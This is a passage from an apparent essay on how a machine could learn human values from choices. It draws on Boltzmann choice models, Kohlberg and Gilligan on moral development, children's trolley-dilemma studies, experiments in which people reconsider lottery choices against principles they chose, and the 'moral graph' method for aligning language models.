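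A Boltzmann learner reveals more because she sometimes picks her second and third choices. If Maya were one, with *β* = 2, she would eventually watch thrillers on about 57% of evenings, comedies on 31% and documentaries on 12%. The predictor can find the difference in reward between two genres by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their shares and dividing it by *β*. For thrillers and documentaries, this gives the correct difference of 0.8.

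Her early mistakes distort the shares at first. Suppose that for 20 evenings she has thrillers and documentaries the wrong way round, and that she then learns the truth. If her choices match the probabilities, the predictor's estimates will be:

| Evenings observed | Thrillers | Documentaries | Estimated advantage of thrillers (truth: 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 57% | −0.80 |
| 200 | 53% | 16% | 0.59 |
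| 2,000 | 57% | 12% | 0.78 |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general guarantee of this kind for the largest-gap measure and conjecture that similar guarantees hold for the other measures. Their proof counts errors only once the learner has tried every option, and the guarantee weakens if she picks some option very rarely. They also admit that Boltzmann choice is a poor model of limited reasoning, because a person would need to know her own rewards exactly to choose in perfect proportion to them.

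These conditions are reasonable for films but not for the footbridge. People don't learn how bad it is to push a man in front of a trolley by trying it occasionally. Even if someone did try it, her feelings afterwards would not be a reliable measure of the act's moral worth, because she might feel guilty about a justified act or feel nothing after a terrible one.

### When values change too

In both models *R*\* never changes, and only the learner's competence grows. Maya would therefore have enjoyed thrillers most from the start, and she gave up some enjoyment on her first four evenings to find that out. But perhaps she preferred documentaries that week, and her taste then changed twice. In that case her regret would be zero, since she watched her favourite genre every evening. The predictor would receive the same list of films either way.

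Either way, it should offer her a thriller tonight. The difference matters more for Tom, who gave a tenth of his wages to famine relief when he was 20 and gives nothing at 40. He may have learned that his donations did little good, or he may have grown used to a comfortable life and stopped caring. A machine that assumes fixed values and growing competence has to treat his early generosity as a beginner's mistake. Assuming that only competence changes comes close to assuming that later moral views are better, and no record of Tom's donations could justify that.

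### Kohlberg's case for later views

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that moral thinking improves in a fixed order. Crain (1985), in *Theories of Development*, describes Kohlberg's core sample of 72 boys aged 10, 13 and 16 from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago. Kohlberg gave his subjects dilemmas such as the case of Heinz, who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. He then classified their reasons, regardless of their verdict.

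He described six stages. At stage 1, a child might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison. At stage 2, the child asks what Heinz would gain, and at stage 3 what a good husband would do. People at stage 4 appeal to law and social order, and people at stage 5 to rights and rules that members of a society could agree on. Stage 6 is reasoning from universal principles of justice.

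Kohlberg wanted to rank these stages as well as describe them. According to Lapsley, Kohlberg saw his theory as a response to Nazism and to social sciences that offered no resources against it. His psychological argument drew on twenty years of repeated interviews. As Perlego's *Kohlberg’s stages of moral development* summarises them, he found that people changed their way of thinking when it could not resolve a dilemma, and that they neither skipped stages nor went back. His philosophical argument was that each stage can settle conflicts that the previous one cannot, and that the best solution is one a person could accept from everybody's position in turn. For example, the druggist could not insist on his price if he imagined being Heinz's wife, but she could still claim the drug after imagining being the druggist.

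A fixed order of stages does little by itself to show that the later ones are better. Most people's eyesight also changes predictably with age, and it gets worse. Wren (2014) points out that we ordinarily use "development" for a change towards something better, so calling a change development already evaluates it. Kohlberg's ranking therefore depends on the philosophical part of his argument, which doesn't settle the footbridge case. Hao and Liu (2016), in *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, take protecting the one person to reflect the respect for equal rights and dignity that Kohlberg prized. But if you had an equal chance of being any of the six people, pushing would cut your risk of death from five in six to one in six. Somebody who sincerely imagined being in each person's position could therefore defend either verdict.

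Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected to the ranking in *In a Different Voice* (1982). She compared two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake said that Heinz should steal because a life is worth more than money. Amy suggested getting a loan or talking to the druggist, and worried about what would happen to the wife if Heinz went to prison. Amy scored lower on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan argued that Amy was attending to relationships and responsibilities, which the scale undervalued because it was built from interviews with boys. Later reviews found little difference between the scores of men and women, but that doesn't answer her main objection. If caring for particular people is a value in its own right, a machine that used Kohlberg's scale would treat it as immaturity and discard it.

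Elliot Turiel challenged Kohlberg's view that children separate morality from authority and convention only late in development. He distinguished moral rules from conventions, and argued that people think moral violations are wrong even when rules or authorities allow them. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) cites research reporting that three-year-olds already distinguish the two kinds of rule. A small child may think that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, long before she can explain why to an interviewer.

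### From outcomes to intentions

Children's judgements of accidents are a better example of apparent progress. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that young children think it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a tiny one on purpose, and older children think the opposite. Almost everyone would see this as more than a change in taste.

Cushman and colleagues studied this shift in 293 children aged four to eight at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt. For example, Jack throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror, while Cliff aims at the mirror but the ball lands in the box. The researchers asked whether each boy was naughty and whether he should be punished. Children gave these answers to the first question about their first story:

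| | Naughty | Should be punished |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt | 77% | 56% |

In the first story, older children condemned accidents much less than younger ones, but condemned failed attempts about equally often. The pattern reversed in the second story, so hearing one story affected judgements of the other. The change seemed to begin with judgements of naughtiness. These statistically accounted for 98% of the link between age and leniency about punishing accidents, whereas judgements about punishment accounted for only 27% of the link between age and judging accidents less naughty.

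This kind of statistical analysis can't establish causation, but the researchers had also randomised the order of the questions. When asked about punishment first, 52% of children would punish the accident, compared with only 30% when asked about naughtiness first. The order made almost no difference to judgements of naughtiness. Cushman and colleagues conclude that children acquire a new concept of wrongness, based on intent, which then restrains their wish to punish. A better understanding of other people's minds or better self-control would not alone explain why one judgement changes before the other.

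Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, suggest instead that preschoolers have the concept of intention but lack the mental control to use it in these tasks, since even infants take intentions into account. In support of this, *Preschoolers Focus on Others’ Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* reports that four-year-olds judged puppets by their intentions when the puppets acted them out, even when the outcomes conflicted with those intentions.

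A four-year-old who wants to punish Jack is making a developmental error on Cushman's account and a bounded-rationality error on Margoni and Surian's. Her answer is the same either way, but a parent who wanted to help would have to teach her something new if Cushman is right and tell the story more clearly if Margoni and Surian are.

Adults also keep some of the younger child's response. Cushman and colleagues describe two nannies who each leave a baby in a locked car on a hot day. One baby survives because the vents happen to be open, and the other dies. Adults tend to judge the two acts equally wrong but punish the second nanny much more. Whether that is a leftover from childhood or a defensible view about punishment is a moral question, and the response lasting into adulthood doesn't settle it.

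### Children's verdicts on the trolley cases

If refusing to push were a sign of unfinished learning, we might expect it to fade as children grow up. Pellizzoni, Siegal and Surian (2010), in *The contact principle and utilitarian moral judgments in young children*, tested 207 preschoolers and 28 adults in three experiments. Pellizzoni (2008), in *Continuity and discontinuity in moral reasoning*, describes the footbridge model as a sloping track with five Lego people at the bottom and a small figure and a big one on a bridge above. Most children aged three to five would hurt one person to save five, but only if nobody had to touch the victim. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* reports that 87% of the children would hurt the one person in the switch case and 27% in the footbridge case, compared with 91% and 31% of adults. Pellizzoni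 found no significant differences between the age groups.

So the refusal appears early and most adults share it, which counts against the idea that people normally outgrow it. The result fits equally well whether the refusal is a value people acquire young or an alarm they never lose.

Other studies found less continuity. Dworazik, Kärtner and colleagues (2019), in *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers*, showed 56 German children aged three to six a ball rolling towards five children, and later gave their mothers the same stories. The mothers tended to reject pushing a child off a bridge to stop the ball, but the children had no clear preference. Unlike their children, the mothers also distinguished pushing from opening a trapdoor by remote control. Older children were more willing to push than younger ones, which took them further from their mothers' view. The stories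 involved injuries rather than deaths, which may have made pushing easier to accept.

In *The basis of utilitarian moral reasoning in children and adults* (Michelin, 2010), pulling a string would save three people and pushing a man would save five. Among Italian children aged four and five, 76% favoured pulling the string and 42% favoured pushing. By the age of six, 85% preferred to save the five. But most Slovenian-Italian bilingual children already favoured pushing at the age of four or five, and adults from the same community accepted pushing more often than other Italians did. Culture or language may therefore matter as much as age.

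Moral judgements also don't shift steadily in one direction at later ages. *Moral dilemmas in females* found children more utilitarian than adults. Hao and Liu tested 204 people in Beijing, aged from eight to seventy, and found that refusals to sacrifice one person followed a curve with age. If willingness to push rises and then falls, a rule that later views are better will favour pushing when we compare children of four and six, and refusing when we compare children of ten with their parents. All these studies compared different people of different ages, so none of them shows how any one person's view changed.

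### Telling development from mere change

Since age isn't enough, a machine would need some other sign that a change was an improvement. One possible sign is that the person can now explain why the earlier view was attractive. The teenager who stops telling his friends all their faults can say he used to do it because friends do sometimes need to hear the truth, and he hadn't yet noticed when they don't. This is better evidence of improvement than a change he can't explain.

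But opposite changes can both pass the test. Someone who comes to favour pushing can say that her old rule appealed to her because pushing people nearly always does harm, while someone who comes to oppose it can say that she liked counting lives because most rescues don't require using anybody. Religious sects also give converts a ready explanation of how they used to live, usually that they were selfish or deceived.

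Another candidate is that people who have held both views prefer the later one. This is true almost by definition, because anyone who has changed views now holds the later one. We would also have to count people who moved in the opposite direction, and even a lopsided count could mislead. Many people who start work in a slaughterhouse get used to killing, and few ever feel again as they did on the first day, but this doesn't show that their first reaction was wrong. James Rest's research in the 1970s provides more useful evidence. He reported that people tend to prefer the most advanced of Kohlberg's stages that they can understand, including stages above their own. A preference for a higher stage can't come from already holding that view, though it might come from liking arguments that sound sophisticated.

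We could also ask whether the change followed from new information. If Tom stopped giving because he read an audit of his charity, we have more reason to trust the change than if he had only bought a bigger house. But this test would miss the clearest progress in the developmental studies. Cushman and colleagues analysed a child's answers to a story only if she had correctly said what the boy wanted and what he did, so a five-year-old who would punish Jack already knows that he didn't mean to break the mirror. At eight she may know nothing more about Jack, but she will better understand why his intention matters. A bad change can also pass the test, since a propagandist can turn people against a minority by telling them nothing but true stories about its worst members.

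Thorough indoctrination could pass all three tests by offering selected facts, explaining away the old view and leaving nobody who wanted to return to it. Kohlberg complained that calling a teacher's yelling "socialization" does not remove the charge of indoctrination. Indoctrination is hard to tell from ordinary moral learning because that also comes from other people. Dworazik and colleagues found that children gave the same answer as their own mothers 71.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for randomly matched pairs. Some of those children may have learned good reasons from their mothers, and others may have learned only the answer.

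Indoctrination usually fails once a person gives the other side a fair hearing. To test whether Tom's change was an improvement, a machine could show him how much good his donations had done, remind him of his reasons at 20, and tell him that people often give less as they get used to comfort. If he still thought he was right to stop, his present view would deserve more weight. If he was embarrassed and started giving again, the machine would have been wrong to treat his generosity as a beginner's mistake.

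## Asking people to reconsider their choices

Asking Tom to look again at his decision to stop giving would be an informal *reconsideration test*. In a full test, an experimenter shows someone a conflict between her choices and a principle she accepts, and records which of the two she revises. The statistician Leonard Savage tested himself in a similar way. He reversed a preference that violated a principle of his own theory, and wrote in 1954, "I have corrected an error."

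Most later experiments have used gambles for money. Gambles are very different from the footbridge dilemma, but an experimenter can state a principle about them exactly and pay participants according to their answers, which gives them a reason to answer carefully.

### The procedure

The most complete version comes from Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, who tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Their experiment had three stages:

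1. *Principles.* Participants saw a series of rules about lotteries, with coloured circles standing for the lotteries. For each rule, they said whether they wanted it to make a choice for them or would rather choose for themselves. They didn't know which lotteries the circles stood for, so they had to judge the rule in general.
2. *Choices.* They answered 33 questions about which lottery they preferred. The researchers took many of these from earlier experiments in which people had broken the rules.
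3. *Conflicts.* Whenever a participant's choices broke a rule she had accepted, the screen showed her the rule and the choices side by side. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Suppose a participant prefers a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. When the $7 lottery is removed, she switches to the 40% chance of $6. She has broken the rule of *irrelevant alternatives*, under which removing an option she didn't want should not change what she picks. The $7 lottery was plainly worse than the $10 one and may have made it look good by comparison.

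The participant chose the rule herself, so the experimenter isn't telling her what a rational person would do. She can also drop the rule as easily as she can change her choices. But some people may accept any rule an experimenter offers, or change their answers whenever a screen shows them a conflict. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a deliberately unattractive opposite of each rule, called a control. *Transitivity*, for instance, is the rule that someone who picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. The control for transitivity has the same person pick C over A. Hardly anyone has a good reason to want that, so the controls show how often people go along with a rule for bad reasons.

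### What people revised

About 85% of participants wanted each of the six ordinary rules, and about 10% wanted each control rule. People who had accepted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not accepted it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The ordinary rules produced 468 conflicts. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of them and dropped the rule in 13%. They left 37% unresolved and made some other change in the remaining 3%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards.

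Correcting for the controls suggests a lower figure. In 124 conflicts with a control, participants changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time. Suppose a fraction *c* of people change their choices to fit any rule they have accepted, and a fraction *r* of the others change them only because they see a real mistake. The observed rate of change is then *m* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*, so *r* = (*m* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). With *m* = 0.47 and *c* = 0.20, *r* is about 0.34. The correction is rough, because people who accept a silly rule may be more confused than most. Nielsen and Rehbeck checked this by looking only at participants who had accepted both a rule and its control. They changed their choices in 40% of conflicts with the ordinary rule and 19% of conflicts with the control, so the difference did not come only from comparing different people.

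The average hides large differences between the rules. This table gives the share of conflicts in which participants changed their choices to fit the rule, with the number of conflicts in brackets:

| Rule | What it requires | Ordinary rule | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Removing an option you didn't pick doesn't change your pick | 78% (63) | 14% (42) |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, you pick A over C | 66% (41) | 0% (22) |
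| Consistency | You choose the same way each time you face the same pair | 79% (52) | 43% (7) |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that two lotteries share with another shared part doesn't change your pick | 55% (22) | 25% (8) |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change your pick | 34% (96) | 24% (29) |
| Dominance | You pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given prize | 29% (194) | 44% (16) |

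Participants were more willing to change their choices to fit the control, a rule to take the worse lottery, than to fit dominance itself. This may mean little, since there were only 16 conflicts, but it does not support the idea that people saw their violations of dominance as mistakes.

### Checking the result

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reran the original analysis and obtained the same figures, but objected to how it counted the evidence. The original tests treated all conflicts as independent, even though one participant could contribute many. The overall average also gave the rules unequal weight, because some had four questions and others only one.

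They therefore calculated, for each person and each rule, the share of violations the person corrected by changing her choices. On this measure, people corrected violations of an ordinary rule clearly more often than violations of its control for only two of the six rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Under the original method, the same would be true of branch independence.

The other rules showed no clear difference, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The control for consistency produced only seven conflicts, so the experiment could have missed even a large effect. The evidence on independence is much stronger, because Nielsen and Rehbeck had also tested that rule online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices in 31% of 471 conflicts with independence and in 31% of 216 conflicts with its opposite, so the rough correction above gives an *r* of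 zero.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 451 people in the United States, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Participants corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its control. The effect was in the same direction as the original result but much smaller, since the laboratory participants had corrected 71% and 17% on the same measure.

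More worryingly, 51% of participants in the new experiment accepted the opposite of the rule. Since 78% accepted the rule itself, at least 29% must have accepted both. A learner that took these people at their word would record two incompatible principles for each of them. Online participants may pay less attention, but a machine that learns from the public will get answers from many inattentive people.

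### Do people reject the principle or fail to understand it?

Savage's own principle was a close relative of independence. In a draw with 100 tickets, suppose option A pays €10 on tickets 1 to 25, while option B pays €15 on tickets 1 to 20 and nothing on tickets 21 to 25. Both options pay the same on the other 75 tickets, so under Savage's principle, what those tickets pay should not affect the choice, but for many people it does. If the other tickets pay €10, A is a certain €10, and B brings a small risk of getting nothing. If the other tickets pay nothing, you will probably get nothing anyway, and B looks more attractive.

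Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study used hypothetical choices of this type, and few of its 29 participants changed their choices after reading the arguments. Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the experiment with larger samples and modern methods, and Bayle and colleagues report that people again kept breaking the principle after hearing the arguments for it.

This could be because people care about certainty and so reject the principle, or because they don't follow the explanation. Bayle and colleagues suggest both. They describe violations of independence as a rejection of the rule, but also point out that independence, branch independence and dominance all involve combinations of lotteries, which people find hard to think about.

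In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, participants also answered ten questions with tempting wrong answers, a standard way of measuring how carefully people think. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. The more careful thinkers were more willing to give up the rule, the opposite of what we would expect if people kept breaking it only because they didn't understand it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some people who changed their choices were deferring to the rule.

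Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, redesigned the test to make it easier to see why someone might want to break a rule. One of their questions offered these two lotteries:

| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and lottery 2 only 38%, so dominance requires choosing lottery 1. But someone who chooses lottery 1 has a 20% chance of winning nothing and learning that lottery 2 would have paid €30. Wanting to avoid that regret is a reason to choose lottery 2 that the dominance rule doesn't take into account.

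Herweg and colleagues also dropped the controls, because they suspected that silly rules make ordinary rules look better by comparison. They let people revise all of their choices about a rule together, whether or not there was a conflict. The 237 participants in their main analysis accepted the four rules much less readily than Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had. Acceptance ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the difference between the studies came from removing the controls.

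A violation counted as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing her choices to fit it. It counted as intentional if she didn't want the rule and kept breaking it. Of the violations that fit either category, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. For dominance, mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common.

The 70% figure is probably too high. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a rule may still not ask to have it applied to her choices, because she expects to follow it anyway. If she then breaks it without noticing and clicks through the last stage, Herweg and colleagues will count her violation as intentional. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method has the opposite problem because it offers revisions only to people who accepted the rule at the start. The proportion of mistakes therefore depends a good deal on how the experimenter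 treats people who do nothing.

### Making the conflict easier to see

A third group of researchers tried to remove misunderstanding instead. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers broke the theory behind independence into six simple principles. Under each principle, two ways of presenting a decision should lead to the same choice. The students saw two of their own answers together and said whether it made sense for the answers to differ, so they did not have to understand an abstract rule.

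The researchers invited 275 of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 came. These students revised 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs of choices to make them agree. When asked to reconsider pairs that already agreed, they changed only 1.9%, so they weren't just changing answers whenever someone asked. But this comparison can't show whether a student made her answers agree because she thought the experimenter valued consistency. Researchers can test for that with an unattractive control, in which they ask people to be consistent with something they have no reason to want.

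Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and the rate of circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Students did not improve on the principle that a choice at a later step should not depend on whether they had given up a safe investment to get there. They broke it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. The researchers suggest that people might judge later gains against the safe investment, though the data did not fit the version of this idea that they tested.

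Benjamin and colleagues also checked whether the students were discovering stable preferences or only making their answers consistent with each other. A student who wanted to look consistent could remove the contradictions within each session but give different final answers in the two sessions. The students' first answers matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time, and their final answers matched 72.2% of the time. The increase is small but unlikely to be chance, so reconsidering seems to have moved people slightly closer to a settled view.

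The students' explanations leave it unclear what that view was. When they revised a choice, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38.4% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers count both as support for the principle. But someone whose wants changed during the experiment may not have been mistaken beforehand, especially if people often construct their preferences when asked.

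### When people leave the conflict alone

Participants left more than a third of the conflicts in Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment unresolved. A learner could settle these itself by trusting either the principle or the choice, but whether that would be safe depends on why the person left the conflict unresolved.

A person who leaves a conflict unresolved may be tired. In a version of the experiment where participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of these conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 65% at the last.

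Someone who keeps an inconsistent pair may be indifferent between the options, and then it hardly matters which one the learner picks. The Cornell students said that some of the options were equally good in 24.9% of the cases where they kept an inconsistent pair. An experimenter who uses real money can check for indifference by adding a few cents to one option. An indifferent person should then choose that option.

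Or she may not see the conflict. The best check is to ask her to explain the conflict in her own words before she decides. If she can't, we can learn little from her answer about either the principle or the choice.

Finally, she may care about something that the principle leaves out. The Cornell students' most common reason for keeping different choices, given 56.8% of the time, was that the situations were different enough. This could be a real reason or an easy excuse, so the learner should ask what the difference is and use her answer to predict what she will say about a new case.

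The headteacher who broke her own distance rule for a friend's son might stand by both the rule and the decision, explaining that the boy looks after his disabled grandmother, who lives beside the school. If this is her real reason, she should also make an exception for a stranger's daughter in the same situation. If she agrees to, the learner has found a value that applies to other cases and that the original rule missed, but if she refuses, it has grounds to suspect that friendship explains the first decision.

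People can also keep both a principle and an exception to it without being able to explain how they fit together. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite the economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, who argue that people sometimes side with a rule and sometimes with a particular decision, and need not abandon either in general. An unexplained exception is therefore a reason for the learner to stay undecided about whether it reflects a moral value or a reasoning error.

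### Comparing two moral cases

Moral judgements can conflict in the same way as choices between gambles. In *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019), Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery studied judgements about pairs of people like the two nannies, who were equally careless but not equally lucky. Some participants read about one person in a pair, and others read about both.

Kneer and Machery found that participants who read about only one person judged that person more harshly if they were unlucky. Most of those who read about both the lucky and the unlucky person judged them equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong, but were more likely to let the outcome affect punishment than blame or wrongness. The outcome also changed how likely people thought the harm had been beforehand, which helps explain the harsher judgments of the unlucky person by those who read only one case.

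This suggests that many people who blame the unlucky person more would not defend the difference if they noticed it. But the experiment compared separate groups, so it didn't record anyone changing her mind. Participants who saw both cases may also have guessed that they were supposed to treat the two people alike. To test reconsideration, researchers would first ask each participant whether luck should affect blame, then show her where her verdicts disagreed with her answer.

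### Asking which value is wiser

In the most ambitious moral version, people directly judge whether a change in values is an improvement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted to give language models something more precise to follow than principles such as "be fair". They tested their method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks the model what she should do.

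A chatbot first interviews each participant about what the model should pay attention to when it answers. If the participant offers a slogan, the chatbot asks about a meaningful choice she has made and what she paid attention to when making it. It summarises her answers on a *values card*. For the abortion question, one person's card might be about helping the girl make her own choice without pushing any agenda, and another's about finding more experienced people in her life who could offer her some perspective.

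Participants then compare cards by reading a story about a fictional person who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and judging whether that person became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call value A wiser than value B in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. This might be because A makes clear what mattered about B, or because A balances B against something else that matters. For example, the teenager who told his friends all their faults no longer needs that rule once he has learned to look for a time when they can use the truth.

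The votes produce a *moral graph*, a network in which each link records that participants judged one value wiser than another in a particular situation. A model can then give most weight to the values ranked wisest for the question it is answering. Unlike counting how many people hold each value, this method can rank a value highly even if few people have learned it, provided others recognise it as an improvement. On the abortion question, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled these women as experts.

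Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process and that 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. These are good signs that people would accept the result, but they don't show that the winning values were better or that anyone had corrected a mistake. The voters also judged a fictional character's change of values, and a person can agree that the character grew wiser without being willing to make the same change.

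Another objection is that a language model writes the stories, and a good story can make almost any change look like growth. Many readers could approve of a story about a woman who clung to a rule against pushing people until she learned to see the five workmen as real human beings. The same readers could also approve of the opposite change, in a story about a woman who thought of lives as numbers until she learned to see the man on the bridge as a real human being.

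The researchers could test how much the stories influence the votes by showing half the participants each change in reverse, with an equally sympathetic story. If most people called the change wiser in both directions, the votes would reflect the stories more than the values. The researchers could also compare these results with those they get using stories written by people who hold each value, and using no story.

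### A test for the footbridge refusal

These experiments suggest that a reconsideration test for the woman on the footbridge would need many participants, because a single person's revision doesn't show how much compliance contributed to it.

In the first session, participants see general principles in random order and choose which ones they want to follow. The list should include principles that favour each answer:

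- When people will die whatever you do, do whatever leaves the fewest dead.
- Never use someone's body to save others without that person's consent.
- If you are going to kill someone, it makes no difference whether you do it by hand or with a lever.

The controls are harder to choose. The opposite of the first principle would be to do whatever leaves the most people dead. Almost nobody would accept it, so it would produce too few conflicts to measure compliance. A better control is arbitrary but not monstrous, such as "When you can't save everyone, save the people whose surnames come first in the alphabet." The experimenters can choose the characters' names so that this rule requires some participants to push and others to refuse. For the third principle, the control could be that killing with a lever is worse than killing by hand.

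Even these controls need a large sample. If 10% of participants accept the alphabet rule and 69% refuse to push, as in Pellizzoni's adult sample, about 70 of 1,000 participants will face a conflict when the rule requires pushing. Since the controls may make the other principles look better than they are, a separate group should see the list without the controls.

Participants then judge the switch case, the footbridge case and the version with a trapdoor and a distant lever, mixed with unrelated cases. The experimenters ask each participant whether she believes the push will work. If she doesn't, her refusal to push may not conflict with the first principle. The experimenters can't make real deaths depend on the answers, but they could have an advice program use her chosen principles to answer later questions, and tell her so. That would give her a reason to think about what each principle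 implies.

In the second session, a few days later, each participant sees her own principles beside her own verdicts. The wording is the same for real principles and controls, and some of the pairs already agree. She first explains the conflict in her own words. She can then change the verdict, drop the principle, change both, leave both alone, or rewrite the principle. The option to rewrite matters because a person who refuses to push may still think that the number of deaths should decide most cases. Finally, she gives her reasons and judges some new cases. A third session several weeks later repeats the test without reminding her of her earlier answers.

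The results could guide a learner as follows:

| What she does | What the learner should infer |
|---|---|
| Decides that pushing is right, explains why, and still thinks so weeks later | The refusal was probably an error by her own standards, if people make this change much more often than they change to fit the control |
| Drops the fewest-deaths principle and keeps the refusal | The principle was probably too general, and the refusal is better evidence of her values |
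| Rewrites the principle, and the new version predicts her verdicts in new cases | She probably has a transferable value that the old principle left out |
| Keeps both, understands the conflict, and can't explain the exception | The question is still open |
| Changes her verdict as readily for the alphabet rule | She may be complying, so her revision says little about her values |

Suppose 40% of the people in conflict with the fewest-deaths principle switch to pushing, and 15% of those in conflict with the alphabet rule do the same. By the earlier formula, about 29% of the people who weren't simply complying changed their verdict because they accepted the principle's implications. Reporting only the 40% would exaggerate how many refusals were mistakes, and reporting only the average would hide the people who rewrote the principle and kept refusing.

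## How trolley verdicts change with facts, wording and order

A reconsideration test for the footbridge refusal needs several sessions and perhaps a thousand participants, so experimenters can run two simpler checks first. They can supply the facts that people may doubt. If someone stops refusing once she believes the push will work, doubt explains her refusal. They can also change something that should make no difference, such as the order of the questions. If someone's verdict depends on the order, a learner should hesitate to record it as a value.

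### How far people doubt the push

Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018), in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, ran seven studies with 968 participants. Even when a story stated what an action would cause, people substituted their own estimates, and these influenced their moral judgements.

In the first study of *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020), 84 online participants read 18 dilemmas, including the trolley cases, chose the morally better option in each, and estimated how likely each outcome was. On average, they gave the push a 68.5% chance of saving the five and the switch an 83.6% chance. Only about one in nine thought the push was certain to work.

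They also doubted that the five would die if nobody pushed, and put the chance that they would die at 74.5%. If the five were sure to die, someone who counted only deaths would push whenever the chance of success was above 20%. With the participants' average estimates for the other outcomes, that threshold rises to about 40%, which is still well below their average estimate of the chance that the push would succeed.

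Shou and Song had earlier asked the same questions about two invented cases in *Decisions in moral dilemmas* (2017). In one, a truck driver must hit either a car with five people inside or a single bystander. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless you push an innocent person off a cliff. Their larger experiment had 401 participants. The table combines the two studies and shows the expected number of survivors out of six people, calculated from the average estimates in each study.

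| Case | Expected survivors if you kill the one | Expected survivors if you don't | Share who favoured killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 4.4 | 1.9 | 55% |
| Truck | 3.9 | 1.9 | 73% |
| Footbridge | 3.6 | 2.1 | 24% |
| Hostages | 2.1 | 2.0 | 41% |

People were less willing to kill on the footbridge, where they expected pushing to save one or two lives, than in the hostage case, where they expected to gain almost nothing by killing. If doubt alone explained the refusals, they should have been least willing in the hostage case. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that something besides doubt keeps people from pushing.

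Shou and Song reached a similar conclusion by a less reliable method. They reported that almost everyone who refused to kill had given killing the higher expected value. But the formula in their paper subtracts the people who might unexpectedly survive each choice, whereas a count of survivors would add them. Five people might survive a refusal and only one might survive an attack, so subtracting them makes killing look better than it should. When they are added instead, the two choices come out almost equal in the hostage case, so doubt about the stated outcomes could explain many of the refusals there.

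People might also have lowered their estimates afterwards to justify a refusal. To check, Shou and Song asked some participants for estimates before their verdicts, and gave others a third option that saved everyone and so left them nothing to justify. The estimates hardly changed.

### Telling people that the push is certain to work

In their second study, Shou and colleagues tried to remove the doubt by telling 138 people that the outcomes "will" happen and 134 others that each had a "100% chance" of happening. Approval of pushing was 35.5% in the first group and 43.3% in the second, and approval of throwing the switch was 78.3% and 82.1%. Across all the dilemmas, the numerical wording clearly increased approval of killing. For the footbridge alone, the 8-point increase has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could be due to chance.

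The gap between the switch and footbridge cases shrank only from 43 points to 39, which suggests that certainty removes about a tenth of it. The true figure may be higher, because nobody asked the second group whether they believed the 100%, and the experiments by Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that many would not have. A better test would have participants give their own estimate after the assurance and would analyze those who accept it separately.

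Someone's estimate of whether the push would work may also miss some of their doubts about the dilemma. *When skeptical, stick with the norm* (2019) reports that people favour rules against killing more often when a dilemma is implausible, and considers two reasons. An unlikely benefit counts for less in a calculation, and people may also resist a story that seems to pressure them into a particular choice. Someone who refuses for the second reason might think the push would very likely work and still reject the story.

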